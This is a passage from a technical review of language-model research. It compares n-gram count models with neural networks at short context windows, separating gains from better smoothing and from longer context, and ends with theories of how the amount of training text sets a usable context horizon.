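As on the Penn Treebank, training on much shorter segments did little harm. The full-context LSTM's perplexity didn't change even with five-word segments, so how far back the training signal reaches doesn't explain the result either.

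### Why the two corpora disagree

At four words, the smoothing gain is 0.30 nats on the Penn Treebank and about zero on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The corpora and the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Penn Treebank | One Billion Word Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Training words | About 1 million | About 0.8 billion |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 793,471 |
| Unknown words in the test text | 5.8% | 0.28% |
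| Settings of the LSTM n-gram | Tuned | Copied from the full-context LSTM |

The obvious explanation is the amount of text. With 800 times as many words, the counts are far more reliable, so a network has less to improve. Goodman found the same with his class-based models.

But the network may also have been too small. Each one-layer LSTM on the large corpus represented its whole context with 128 numbers and used them to score 793,471 words. With embeddings of 128 numbers as well, the network had roughly 200 million parameters, nearly all in the two tables with one entry per word. The Kneser-Ney count model had more room to store information from the training text, with 1.76 billion parameters, as Chelba and colleagues report in the 2013 paper that introduced the benchmark.

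There is evidence from another large corpus that networks of this kind underfit, meaning they fail to learn regularities in the training text. *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019) describes a full-context LSTM for LibriSpeech, a speech recognition dataset of read books. The LSTM had two layers with 2,048 units each and a 128-number input, similar to the two-layer network above. It used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Removing the dropout lowered its test perplexity from 74.8 to 69.9, and adding a third layer lowered it further to 67.2, a total reduction of 0.11 nats. The LSTM n-grams on the One Billion Word Benchmark also used dropout.

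The zero is weak evidence, though a better network might not have beaten the counts at four words either. The better counts and the small network probably both contributed to the result. Counts from 0.8 billion words are much better than counts from a million, but a network with a 128-number bottleneck is a poor tool for measuring the difference.

The same caution applies to the total gain over counts. The full-context networks in this experiment reached perplexities of 48 and 43, while the larger LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues reached 30.0 on the same benchmark. The two-layer network gained 0.46 nats over counts, little more than half of the larger network's 0.81. Chelba and colleagues didn't cut the larger network to four words, so it is unknown how much of the rest comes from better smoothing and how much from longer context.

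**The count model matters as well.** In the 2013 paper, Chelba and colleagues list several 5-gram models trained on the benchmark. Any of them could be the baseline for the one-layer LSTM 5-gram, at 70:

| 5-gram count model | n-grams kept | Perplexity | Smoothing gain of the LSTM in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 1.1 billion | 67.6 | −0.03 |
| Katz | 1.1 billion | 79.9 | 0.13 |
| Katz | 15 million | 127.5 | 0.60 |
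| Kneser-Ney | 15 million | 243.2 | 1.25 |

The smaller models are pruned, meaning that most of their n-grams have been deleted to save memory. In practice people often prune heavily, which badly degrades Kneser-Ney smoothing. An engineer who replaced a pruned Kneser-Ney model with a four-word LSTM would see a very large improvement and might well credit it to the network's better smoothing, when nearly all of it would come from undoing the pruning.

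Count models can instead look too good if passages of the test text also occur in the training text. Long n-grams then match copied passages, and the model predicts the next word almost perfectly. Irie found this problem in TED-LIUM, a dataset of recorded talks. Going from 4-grams to 6-grams cut perplexity on the development text from 105.4 to 86.2, a gain of 0.20 nats, but the gain on the test text was only 0.03 nats. The difference arose because the development text overlapped with part of the training text. He suggests treating any large gain from counts beyond n = 4 as a warning sign. The One Billion Word Benchmark is fairly safe from this problem because its creators removed duplicate sentences, which shrank it from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion.

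### A sweep from one word to seventeen

Tarján, Szaszák and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation on N-gram Approximated RNNLMs for Recognition of Morphologically Rich Speech*, trained LSTM n-grams with nine different windows on 3.4 million words of transcripts from Hungarian customer service calls. Hungarian has very many word forms and a flexible word order, so exact matches are rarer than in English. All the models could use words from previous sentences, and the count models used Kneser-Ney smoothing without pruning.

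The full-context LSTM had a perplexity of 44.6. The gains are in nats:

| Preceding words | Kneser-Ney | LSTM n-gram | Smoothing gain | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130.8 | 125.0 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 92.4 | 77.8 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 64.2 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 7 | | 52.4 | | 0.16 |
| 9 | | 49.5 | | 0.10 |
| 13 | | 47.1 | | 0.05 |
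| 17 | | 46.4 | | 0.04 |

With one preceding word, the counts are nearly as good as the network, presumably because most common word pairs occur often enough to count. Each added word makes counting harder, and the smoothing gain rises steadily, from less than a third of the context gain with two words to twice the context gain with five.

The order matters a lot here too, because the four extra words help the network nearly twice as much as they help the count model. When the window grows from one word to five, changing the estimator first attributes 0.05 nats to smoothing and 0.82 to context, while changing the window first attributes 0.43 to smoothing and 0.44 to context.

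Tarján and colleagues calculate that a 4-gram LSTM recovers about 52% of the full network's improvement over 4-gram counts, or 21.5 of 41.1 perplexity points. In nats, the share is 44%. The same gain in nats removes more perplexity points when perplexity is higher, so measuring in points gives a larger share to whichever change comes first.

The controls could probably have been better. They used the full-context network's settings, apart from a different batch size and less dropout, and Tarján and colleagues don't mention tuning them for each window. Better controls would raise the smoothing gains and lower the context gains. The results were almost the same when the models predicted pieces of words instead of whole words. With four preceding pieces, the smoothing gain was 0.36 nats and the context gain was 0.26 nats.

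Another experiment in the Hungarian study also tests the smoothing explanation. An n-gram table is easier to use in a speech recogniser than an LSTM, so the researchers tried to transfer the LSTM's knowledge into a table. They generated 100 million words of text with the full-context LSTM, counted the n-grams, and mixed the resulting model with the original Kneser-Ney model. With four preceding words as context, this lowered the perplexity from 84.4 to 72.8, a reduction in loss of 0.15 nats. With word pieces and a billion generated tokens, the perplexity fell from 74.7 to 60.8, or by 0.21 nats, which is more than half of the LSTM 5-gram's smoothing gain on the same pieces.

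The mixture is still an n-gram table limited to four tokens, so the improvement must come from better estimation. The improvement also suggests that the table isn't the main obstacle. The generated text contains many plausible sequences that the real training text lacks, and a table can store their counts once another model has generated them.

### Deeper networks with three words of context

The 2017 results made it reasonable to suspect that networks smooth better only when text is scarce. In *Investigation on LSTM Recurrent N-gram Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Tüske, Schlüter and Ney (2018) of RWTH Aachen University tested much deeper LSTM n-grams, with up to six layers and newer training methods, on English and German speech recognition tasks. They report perplexities nearly 50% lower than those of count models in three domains, a total gap of almost 0.69 nats.

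Tüske and colleagues then compared the two kinds of model using the same three preceding words as context. A deep LSTM 4-gram significantly outperformed large count models, including ones that mixed several sets of counts. They attribute this to the LSTM being much better at backing off and smoothing, and conclude that longer context explains only part of the total gap.

This changes how to read the tie on the One Billion Word Benchmark, because a positive smoothing gain is much stronger evidence than a gain of zero. The deep networks had an advantage at three words, where counts are more reliable than at four and a network has less to add. The claim that LSTM smoothing has no significant advantage for short contexts on large amounts of data now looks too general, though it was true of the networks that Chelba and colleagues tried. Adding a second layer to their network had already moved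 the result slightly in the same direction, from 70 to 68.

However, the two studies differ in text as well as depth. Training a six-layer LSTM 5-gram on the One Billion Word Benchmark would test the effect of depth directly. With 0.8 billion words of matched text, the gain at four words might still be small.

Tüske and colleagues also found less reason to mix their best networks with count models, which is consistent with the networks smoothing better. Early feedforward networks gained a lot from such mixing. If mixing no longer helps much, the network has probably learned most of the information in the counts.

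### How far back the gains reach

The deep LSTM n-grams kept improving significantly up to about 40-grams, roughly three times the length that Chelba and colleagues had found useful. The difference could be due to better networks or to windows that could include previous sentences. The Hungarian table also suggests that longer context helps, since the full-context LSTM still has a small advantage over one limited to a window of seventeen words.

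Speech recognition stopped improving earlier, at around 20-grams. A recogniser combines the language model with evidence from the audio, so better probabilities reduce errors only if they change which transcript ranks first. Irie fitted the relationship between word error rate and loss on two English datasets. In both, the logarithm of the error rate fell by about 0.4 for every nat of reduction in loss. A saving of 0.05 nats would therefore reduce an error rate of 10% to about 9.8%. On the Hungarian calls, context more than thirteen words back reduced the loss by about that much, so it isn't surprising that gains from very long windows are visible in perplexity but hard to find in transcripts.

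## Convolutional networks and transformers with short windows

A convolutional network has a fixed window by design, so it can serve as a control without resetting its state or cutting its input. A transformer can also serve as a control if it receives only the last k tokens, but it often predicts poorly from so little text. The network with the lowest loss for a three-token window may not be the best one for a thirty-token window.

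### Gated convolutions

Dauphin and colleagues built their 2017 network from layers of the form

h(X) = (X ∗ W + b) × σ(X ∗ V + c)

X holds the vectors from the layer below, and ∗ is a convolution, which forms weighted sums over a few neighbouring positions. W, V, b and c are learned parameters. The function σ turns each entry of the second bracket into a number between 0 and 1, which acts as a gate on the matching entry of the first bracket. An LSTM has similar gates, but it also needs a forget gate because it carries its memory from word to word.

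"Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks" varied the window on the One Billion Word Benchmark and WikiText-103, keeping the best combination of depth and kernel width for each window. Longer windows helped on both, but the gains shrank quickly beyond about 20 words and drastically beyond 40. Short windows hurt performance more on WikiText-103. Even there, about 30 tokens were enough for strong results, although the average article has about 4,000.

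A plateau was almost inevitable on the One Billion Word Benchmark because its shuffled sentences average about 20 words, so few predictions have more than 40 useful words before them. WikiText-103 has plenty of earlier text, and the plateau there could come from the text or from the network.

Dauphin and colleagues concluded that language modelling doesn't strictly need the unlimited context of recurrent networks. Their eight-layer convolutional network, with a window of 25 tokens, had a perplexity of 44.9 on WikiText-103, while an LSTM with no fixed limit on context had 48.7. The lowest loss possible with unlimited context can't be higher than the lowest possible with 25 tokens, so the LSTM's estimation error must have been at least 0.08 nats higher. The comparison shows that this LSTM made poor use of distant text, but it doesn't establish that distant text is of little use.

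They also pointed out that recurrent networks do well when the training signal stops after 40 steps, but this cutoff doesn't limit how many earlier words a network can use.

The 40-word figure is out of date. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, reviews earlier work and puts the plateau at about 1,024 tokens for later transformers on WikiText and around 10,000 for larger models trained on internet-scale text.

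A fixed window can be long. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, the two main convolutional networks had perplexities of 38.1 and 31.9, against 67.6 for the Kneser-Ney 5-gram model. These are advantages of 0.57 and 0.75 nats. The networks' kernel widths add up to windows of 76 and 57 tokens, several times the length of an average sentence. In practice they were full-context models, so their advantage combines better smoothing with longer context, as an LSTM's does.

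One of the paper's side experiments shows how a control can be too weak. Removing the gates makes the whole stack of convolutions linear up to the final softmax, like the 2003 network without its hidden units. This version had a perplexity of 115, which is 0.53 nats worse than the 5-gram model, even though it could use more words of context. Replacing each gate with a plain product of the two brackets lowered the perplexity to 61, so most of the loss in performance came from the network's inability to combine words.

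### The 2003 network with modern training

Sun and Iyyer asked in 2021 how good the feedforward network of Bengio and colleagues would be with modern training. Their version had a window of 15 tokens and, in its standard form, five learned weighted averages of the embeddings further back. These are validation perplexities on WikiText-103:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
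| Old design, small | 32 | 216.0 |
| Old design, large | 221 | 128.2 |
| Modernised, 1 layer | 123 | 52.8 |
| Modernised, 4 layers | 128 | 38.3 |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 | 31.7 |
| 16 layers, plain average of the distant text | 148 | 37.7 |
| 16 layers, no distant text | 146 | 41.9 |
| 16 layers, no layer normalisation | 148 | 33.0 |
| 16 layers, older training algorithm | 148 | 418.5 |
| 16 layers, no residual connections | 148 | 660.0 |
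| Transformer, 16 layers | 148 | 25.0 |

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the training signal a direct path through a deep network. Without these connections, the 16-layer network did much worse than the small one-layer network of the old design. It did almost as badly when trained with ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

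A control with a perplexity of 660 is obviously too weak, but the difference between 4 and 16 layers is easier to miss. A 4-layer network performs respectably, yet its loss is 0.19 nats higher than that of a 16-layer network.

Most of the progress since the old design seems to have come from better estimation. With only three preceding tokens, the modernised network had a perplexity of 87. That is 0.91 nats better than the small old network and 0.39 nats better than the large one. A longer window can't explain any of this improvement unless the old networks used fewer than three preceding tokens.

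### Feedforward networks and transformers on short prefixes

Sun and Iyyer tested how much of the transformer's remaining lead came from longer context by removing the averages of distant text and training both kinds of network on prefixes of 3 to 50 tokens. All the models had 16 layers and about 148 million parameters.

The feedforward network did better than the transformer with prefixes shorter than about 20 tokens. Its perplexity fell from 87 with three tokens to about 40 with 50 tokens, then levelled off. The transformer kept improving as the prefix grew.

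A transformer is therefore the wrong control in this setting when the window is three or four tokens. Suppose a three-token transformer had a perplexity of 100 (an invented figure). Measured against the full-context transformer's 25.0, the context gain would be 1.39 nats, compared with 1.25 nats when the feedforward network is the control. The extra 0.14 nats would come from the short-window transformer's weakness but would be reported as a benefit of longer context.

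The paper has no n-gram model, so we can't use its results to measure the gain from better smoothing. The depth was also the same at every window, so either network might have done better at some windows with a different shape.

The feedforward network's separate weights for each position may help when the window is only a few tokens long, because the network can learn how a word two places back affects the next word. Attention gets token order only from its position information, and its main strength, selecting the relevant tokens from many, is of little use when there are only three. As the window grows, the feedforward network needs new weights for each added position, while attention reuses the same ones.

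On the Penn Treebank, however, separate weights seemed to hurt, since an LSTM easily beat a feedforward network that saw the same four words. Two differences from Sun and Iyyer's experiment probably matter. WikiText-103 has about a hundred times as much text for learning those weights, and their network was much deeper and better trained.

Bhatti (2025), in *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints*, trained several character-level networks on about a megabyte of Shakespeare, and attention did better than a feedforward network. The test loss was 2.32 nats per character for the feedforward network, 2.13 for a single attention layer and 2.01 for a three-layer transformer. This is weak evidence about windows of a few tokens, because the networks saw 128 characters, far beyond the crossover at about 20 tokens. The feedforward network also had 18 times as many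 parameters as the single attention layer and trained for three short passes instead of four.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, transformers with eight-token contexts beat far larger ones on the earliest tokens. The paper also shows that among models with 1,024-token contexts, larger ones did better at every position except the first, where there is no context and even a small model can learn how often each token occurs. At the fifth position, every model has four tokens to work from, so the lowest achievable loss is the same at every size and the whole improvement must come from lower estimation error. Better estimation from a handful of tokens therefore still mattered for transformers much larger than the LSTMs that tied with counts on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The paper doesn't compare these transformers with counts, so the size of their smoothing gain is unknown.

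### A small average gap and a large one on some words

LAMBADA is a collection of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence. Sun and Iyyer trained both networks on the accompanying text, about 203 million tokens. They then measured how often each network's top choice was the right word, both on these passages and on a control set that doesn't require long context:

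| Network | Words that need long context | Control words |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Transformer | 30.6% | 35.8% |

On the control words, the feedforward network was fairly close to the transformer. On the words that need long context, it almost never succeeded.

This feedforward network wasn't a strict fixed-window model, because it took the averages of distant text as input along with the last 15 tokens. The averages may convey a passage's topic, but they blur individual words together, and the missing word in a LAMBADA passage is often a name or an object that appeared once or twice many sentences earlier.

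The overall perplexities on the LAMBADA text were 44.5 for the feedforward network and 41.8 for the transformer, a difference of only 0.06 nats per token. Sharan and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which a small average gain includes a large benefit on a few tokens.

The feedforward network with the same 15-token window did much worse on enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each token in enwik8 is a single character, so the window covers only two or three words. The network had a loss of 1.63 bits per character, compared with 1.12 for the transformer.

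### Giving transformers a local layer

If transformers handle nearby tokens poorly, a full-context transformer may benefit from changes that help it use them. Sun and Iyyer tried two changes to the first layer. One replaced attention with the feedforward network's way of joining nearby embeddings, and the other limited attention to the previous five tokens. Both lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 25.0 to 24.1, a drop of 0.04 nats. A single result of that size could be due to chance, but both changes also improved results on the other two word-level datasets. Limiting attention in every layer did not help.

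More recent papers report similar results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduced "Canon layers", which add a weighted sum of the few preceding tokens' vectors at several places in a network. Even fixed random weights gave large gains. Its sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), describes attention as excessive for such short transfers. *Convolution for Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with a convolution just before attention had higher average accuracy on downstream tasks than matched transformers.

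These gains come from models with long contexts, so they don't measure how far a short-window transformer is from the best result possible with its window. But they suggest that in a control with a four-token window, a transformer with a local layer might do considerably better than a plain one, because information only has to move short distances.

### Sources with a known answer

On real text, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could achieve. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* by generating text from random n-gram models, so they knew the true probabilities. Each symbol's probability depended only on the previous n − 1 symbols.

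They used two main kinds of source. In an arbitrary source, each context has its own unrelated probabilities. In a shared source, each symbol has a vector and the probabilities depend on a combination of the vectors in the context, so similar contexts lead to similar predictions. From each source they drew 50,000 training strings. They then measured the divergence between the true model and each trained one, which is the estimation error added up over a whole string:

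| Source | Best counts | Feedforward | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared, n = 6, 16 symbols | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared, n = 4, 256 symbols | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Shared, n = 12, 256 symbols | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

Counting easily outperformed the feedforward network on the arbitrary source. There are about a million contexts of five symbols, and evidence about one doesn't help predict what follows the others, so a network that generalises between them makes mistakes. On the shared sources, the feedforward network outperformed counting every time, by a wide margin when n was large. The smoothing gain therefore depends on the language as well as the network. It is positive on ordinary text because similar words follow "spaniel" and "dog".

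The transformer was worse than the feedforward network on all the shared sources. With short contexts, it was also slightly worse than counts without Kneser-Ney smoothing. Longer context can't explain any of these differences because the earlier symbols carry no extra information. Using the transformer as the control on the last source and a better network as the full-context model could produce a measured context gain of up to 22.8 per string, although the true gain is zero.

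The transformers could attend to the whole string, while the feedforward network received exactly the right window, so part of the transformers' error may come from having to learn where the window ends. Svete and colleagues found that attention that can give a symbol zero weight did slightly better than ordinary attention, which gives every symbol some weight.

### Many models at the same short windows

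Das, Cagnetta and colleagues made the fullest recent comparison in *What's in a Tree?* (2026). They trained many kinds of model on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, and compared the models' losses given 2 to 31 preceding tokens.

The paper's own model, the tree-gram, is also a fixed-window network. It merges the vectors of neighbouring tokens, then merges the results, continuing up a tree until it has combined the whole window. It then passes the information back down to the last position, where it makes its prediction.

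| Model | Result as n grows |
|---|---|
| Smoothed counts (up to n = 8) | About equal to tree-grams at small n, then worse |
| Longest match in the training text, mixed with single-word frequencies | Best at n = 4, then worse, then level |
| Feedforward network | Improves up to n = 16, worse at n = 32 |
| Tree-gram | Improves throughout |
| Deep transformers and similar models | About equal to tree-grams up to n = 8, then better |

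The deep models in the last row trained on about six times as many tokens. Several designs converged to nearly the same loss at each n, which Das and colleagues take as an estimate of the conditional entropy. This agreement is good evidence but not proof, since all the designs could miss the same regularities.

If the estimate is right, the near tie between counts and tree-grams at small n is more informative than the one on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where the network may have been too weak. At small n the tree-gram appears to be close to the floor, so the counts must be close to it too, and no network could have done much better. That is plausible for very simple stories with 8,192 different tokens. By n = 8, about 60% of the sequences occur only once, and the counts do worse than the tree-gram.

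A second experiment compared tree-grams with transformers of 1 to 12 layers. For each n, the transformers had the same window and number of training steps as the tree-gram, and about as many parameters. The tree-grams beat the shallow transformers up to about n = 8, while deep transformers won at longer windows. Depth may not be the only reason, because matching the parameters made the shallow transformers much wider. At n = 8, the one-layer transformer had a width of 2,240 and the twelve-layer transformer had a width of 704.

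Even the deep transformers in this second experiment could probably have done better. Das and colleagues cut the training text into separate blocks of n tokens and scored only the last prediction in each. At n = 8, only one in seven training predictions had the full window. They also tuned the tree-grams more thoroughly than the transformers.

These results don't fully agree with those of Sun and Iyyer. On TinyStories, the feedforward network was worse than the tree-gram at every window, and therefore worse than the deep models too. On WikiText-103, Sun and Iyyer's feedforward network beat a 16-layer transformer when the context was shorter than 20 tokens. The most likely explanation is that the TinyStories baseline follows the older design, and Sun and Iyyer's ablations show how much worse that design performs. The texts and tokens also differ. Neither result is enough to establish a general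 rule about which architecture smooths best.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) also uses TinyStories, but only 8% of its training text. The study trained a separate six-layer transformer for each window length (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens). As the window grew, the test loss fell over most of the range and then levelled off. The training loss fell faster, so the gap between the two widened, especially at the longest windows. Longer contexts gave the network more useful information but also more opportunity to memorise its training text. Every model had the same training settings and number of steps, so tuning each one separately might change the window length at which the test loss levels off. The study has no n-gram baseline.

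### The best network at each window

The best control at window k is the network with the lowest loss, even if it uses fewer than k tokens. On WikiText-103, results from three papers show how much the choice can matter:

| Network | Preceding tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, Sun and Iyyer | 3 | 87 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, Dauphin and colleagues | 25 | 44.9 |
| Transformer, Press and colleagues | 32 | 25.0 |
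| Convolutional, 14 layers, Dauphin and colleagues | 47 | 37.2 |
| Feedforward, Sun and Iyyer | 50 | About 40 |
| Transformer, Sun and Iyyer | At least 384 | 25.0 |
| Transformer, Press and colleagues | 3,072 | 17.9 |

The figures mix validation and test text, but for Sun and Iyyer's transformer that changes the loss by only 0.04 nats.

The transformer of Press and colleagues did far better with 32 tokens than the feedforward network did with 50, so the feedforward network must be at least 0.47 nats above its floor, apart from the small difference in test text. Its plateau near 40 is a limit of the network and is almost no evidence of how useful the next few tokens are. The plateau that Dauphin and colleagues found is also suspect, since their 14-layer network was about 0.40 nats above its floor.

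With the best full-context network in the table, the estimated gain from context beyond 50 tokens is 0.80 nats if the feedforward network is the control and 0.33 nats if the 32-token transformer is. More than half of the larger estimate therefore comes from using a weak control.

The full-context network needs the same care. Sun and Iyyer's transformer, with hundreds of tokens of context, only matched the 32-token transformer. Comparing those two would show no gain from longer context, although the stronger pair shows a clear one.

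For windows of three or four tokens, the candidates should always include a deep feedforward network, an LSTM and a transformer with a local layer. A mixture of them may do better still, as mixtures of neural and n-gram models did in 2003. Researchers should choose between them using validation text, because choosing by test score favours a network that scored well by chance.

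## What lies beyond the window, and how training data changes the answer

How much a longer window can help depends on how quickly H_k, the lowest possible loss with k tokens of context, falls as k grows. For real text, the best available estimate of H_k is the lowest loss that any network has reached with k tokens of context. Apart from sampling error, this estimate may be too high but cannot be too low.

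A single loss measurement isn't enough to tell how far the loss is above H_k. Training the same kind of network on increasing amounts of text gives a better idea. If the loss at a given k is still dropping, it hasn't reached H_k. If it stops dropping, and other designs stop at the same value, it is probably close to H_k.

Cagnetta and colleagues did this with position losses. They trained networks from scratch on subsets of TinyStories and WikiText-103, tuning them for each amount of text. On TinyStories, the losses at short lengths settled on nearly the same curve for three kinds of transformer, for Mamba (a recurrent design) and for a count-based model that uses the longest match in the training text. With this much simple text, counts apparently predict about as well as networks at the shortest windows, as Das and colleagues also found.

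On TinyStories, the researchers trusted the curve enough to fit it only from 1 to 16 tokens. On WikiText, only the first three points had clearly converged, so the estimates of H_k for Wikipedia articles are good up to about three tokens and are only loose upper estimates after that.

Large pretrained models can use longer contexts because they have trained on far more text. But the test text then comes from a different source than the training text, and Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the losses then need not converge to the true entropy. Pretrained models can also do poorly at very short contexts. Shi and colleagues compared three of them on web text and found that RecurrentGemma-9B had much higher losses than the other two at the shortest contexts, and they left three of its points out of their fit. So pretrained models are more useful for long contexts, while networks trained for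 a short window give better estimates at short ones.

### Loss keeps falling for thousands of characters

In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and took the results to mean that the conditional entropy levels off at around 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a continuing decline, proportional to 1/√N for N characters.

Scheibner and colleagues repeated the game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured the loss with up to about 10,000 characters of context. On web pages, the loss was still falling slowly at the longest lengths for all four models. Every page had at least 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so the result applies to unusually long pages.

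The pattern depended on the genre. With one of the models, OLMo 2 1B, the loss also kept falling on Wikipedia articles, but on poems it was much higher and seemed to level off. Poems may contain less long-range structure that helps prediction, or the model may have trained on less poetry. Scheibner and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

The loss can fall even if H_k doesn't. Distant text can help a network that hasn't fully learned the language, for instance by showing how a rare technical term is used, even if a perfect predictor would gain nothing from it. The drop in loss would then come from lower estimation error.

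Some evidence doesn't depend on a model. Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance, and found a small amount of mutual information between characters thousands of places apart. On the web pages, it fell very slowly, roughly as distance to the power −0.12. But two distant characters can be related through the text between them, in which case a predictor that already has that text may gain nothing from the distant character. Together, the two findings make it likely that H_k keeps falling for thousands of characters, but neither establishes it alone.

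It is unclear where the decline ends. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, read the losses off the published curves and fitted them with a theory in which every document has hidden properties, such as its topic or style. The reader infers these gradually. If η stands for the hidden properties and D_K for the last K tokens, the uncertainty about the next token that comes from not knowing η is

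I(η; next token | D_K) = I(η; D_{K+1}) − I(η; D_K)

The right-hand side is how much one more token reveals about the document. The first few sentences of a news report reveal a lot about its subject, while the fortieth usually adds little, so the benefit of further context shrinks but doesn't disappear.

For OLMo 2, the fitted floors are 0.72 bits per character on web text, 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. These estimates are rough, because the floor on the same web text ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 bits depending on the model, although a true floor depends only on the text. For two of the models, the measured loss was still falling where the fitted curve had nearly levelled off. Scheibner and colleagues regard their data as consistent with a floor of zero.

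Average uncertainty falls slowly as the context grows, but some predictions change much more. With longer contexts, OLMo 2 predicted a larger share of tokens with near certainty, and its uncertainty about the others fell slowly. The two effects contributed about equally to the drop in average uncertainty. Suppose a newspaper article mentions only one councillor. After the four words "in a statement, Councillor", almost any surname could come next, but the rest of the article makes the right one nearly certain. Such tokens are rare, so they lower the average only a little, but however long the context already is, extending it can make more of them predictable.

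The models also learn to use distant text late in training. Scheibner and colleagues trained one of the four models and measured its loss during training. At short context lengths, the loss quickly came close to its final value, while at long context lengths it fell much more slowly.

### How the amount of training text sets a horizon

Cagnetta and colleagues have a theory that explains this delay and predicts how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. It starts from a usable horizon n*(P), the greatest distance at which a network trained on P tokens can benefit from earlier text. This horizon can be much shorter than the window the network's design allows.

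If the window is long enough not to get in the way, the loss is, up to constant factors,

L(P) ≈ H_{n*(P)} + sum from n = 1 to n*(P) of E_n(P)

The first term is the lowest loss possible with the tokens inside the horizon. E_n(P) is the extra loss from imperfect use of the token n places back. The sum is again entropy plus estimation error, but with the entropy measured at the usable horizon. More training text can lower the loss by extending the horizon or by improving predictions within it.

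The horizon depends on whether the training text is large enough to reveal a relationship between tokens at distance n. For every pair of tokens μ and ν, take

C_μν(n) = P(μ, then ν n places later) − P(μ) P(ν)

This is zero if the two tokens occur at that distance as often as chance would predict. The values for all pairs form a matrix, and its largest singular value, ‖C(n)‖, measures the strongest pattern of correlation at that distance. An estimate of C(n) from P tokens has sampling noise of about 1/√P, so the pattern stands out only if

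‖C(n)‖ > c / √P

for some constant c. A correlation half as strong therefore takes four times as much text to detect.

The theory then assumes two power laws. Correlations weaken with distance, and the conditional entropy approaches its limit H_∞ as the context grows:

‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^(−β)

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

Putting the first into the noise condition gives the horizon, and putting the horizon into the second gives the entropy there:

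n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

H_{n*(P)} − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

If the errors within the horizon shrink fast enough, the whole loss above H_∞ falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). Both γ and β come from measurements at a fixed amount of text, so the researchers could predict the slope of the learning curve without fitting anything to it.

The noise condition is plausible but does not always hold. Cagnetta and colleagues mention artificial languages in which convolutional networks learn from less text than the condition would require.

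### Tests on stories and Wikipedia

The measured exponents for the two collections, and the 95% intervals for the slopes of the actual learning curves, are:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted slope, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Actual slope, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
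| Actual slope, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Actual slope, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

On TinyStories, ten times as much training text extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and removes 35% of the remaining loss above H_∞. On WikiText, it extends the horizon by a factor of 3.4 and removes 28%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with maximum context sizes of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens on TinyStories, and 128 and 512 on WikiText. The learning curves had a common slope across a broad range of training text sizes, as the theory predicts when the horizon is much shorter than the window. A longer window adds little in this range because there isn't yet enough text to learn how to use it. With more text, the horizon approaches the window's edge and the prediction should fail. This may be why the slope on TinyStories drops as the fit includes more points.

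The theory also predicts the learning curve at each context length n. If the loss is multiplied by n^γ and the amount of text is divided by n^(2β), the curves for all n should coincide. They nearly did on both collections. The main exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves coincided more closely with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below its measured range.

The agreement is impressive for a theory without free parameters, but it covers short distances. Even with the most training text, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens. For WikiText, γ comes from three points and β comes from distances of up to 32 tokens. Correlations decay at a different rate beyond that range.

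The treatment of H_∞ is another weakness. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the power law to the loss itself instead of the loss minus H_∞, which in effect treats H_∞ as negligible at these lengths. But De Giuli's fitted floor for Wikipedia is well above zero. Subtracting a floor like that would make the curve steeper, increase γ, and change the predicted slope.

If the power law continued indefinitely, there would be no natural place to stop extending the window. At the measured values of γ, each doubling of the context removes 20% of the remaining distance to H_∞ on TinyStories and 17% on WikiText. For any γ below 1, the past and future of the text would share an infinite amount of information, so the bound that Sharan and colleagues proved for short windows would be uninformative.

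### Why counts should learn more slowly

The predicted slope depends on networks learning quickly within their horizon. Let δ describe how fast the errors there shrink, so that E_n(P) falls roughly as P^(−δ) at a given n. The loss above H_∞ then falls as

P^(−min(δ, γ/(2β)))

If δ is larger than γ/(2β), the horizon is the bottleneck and the statistics of the text determine the slope. If δ is smaller, the network can detect useful correlations long before it learns to use them well, and slow learning within the horizon determines the slope.

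Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption on TinyStories for context lengths up to 12. At every length, the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted overall slope. They had to estimate each limit from the same curve, choosing the value that gave the straightest line on a logarithmic plot, so the result supports the assumption but does not test it independently.

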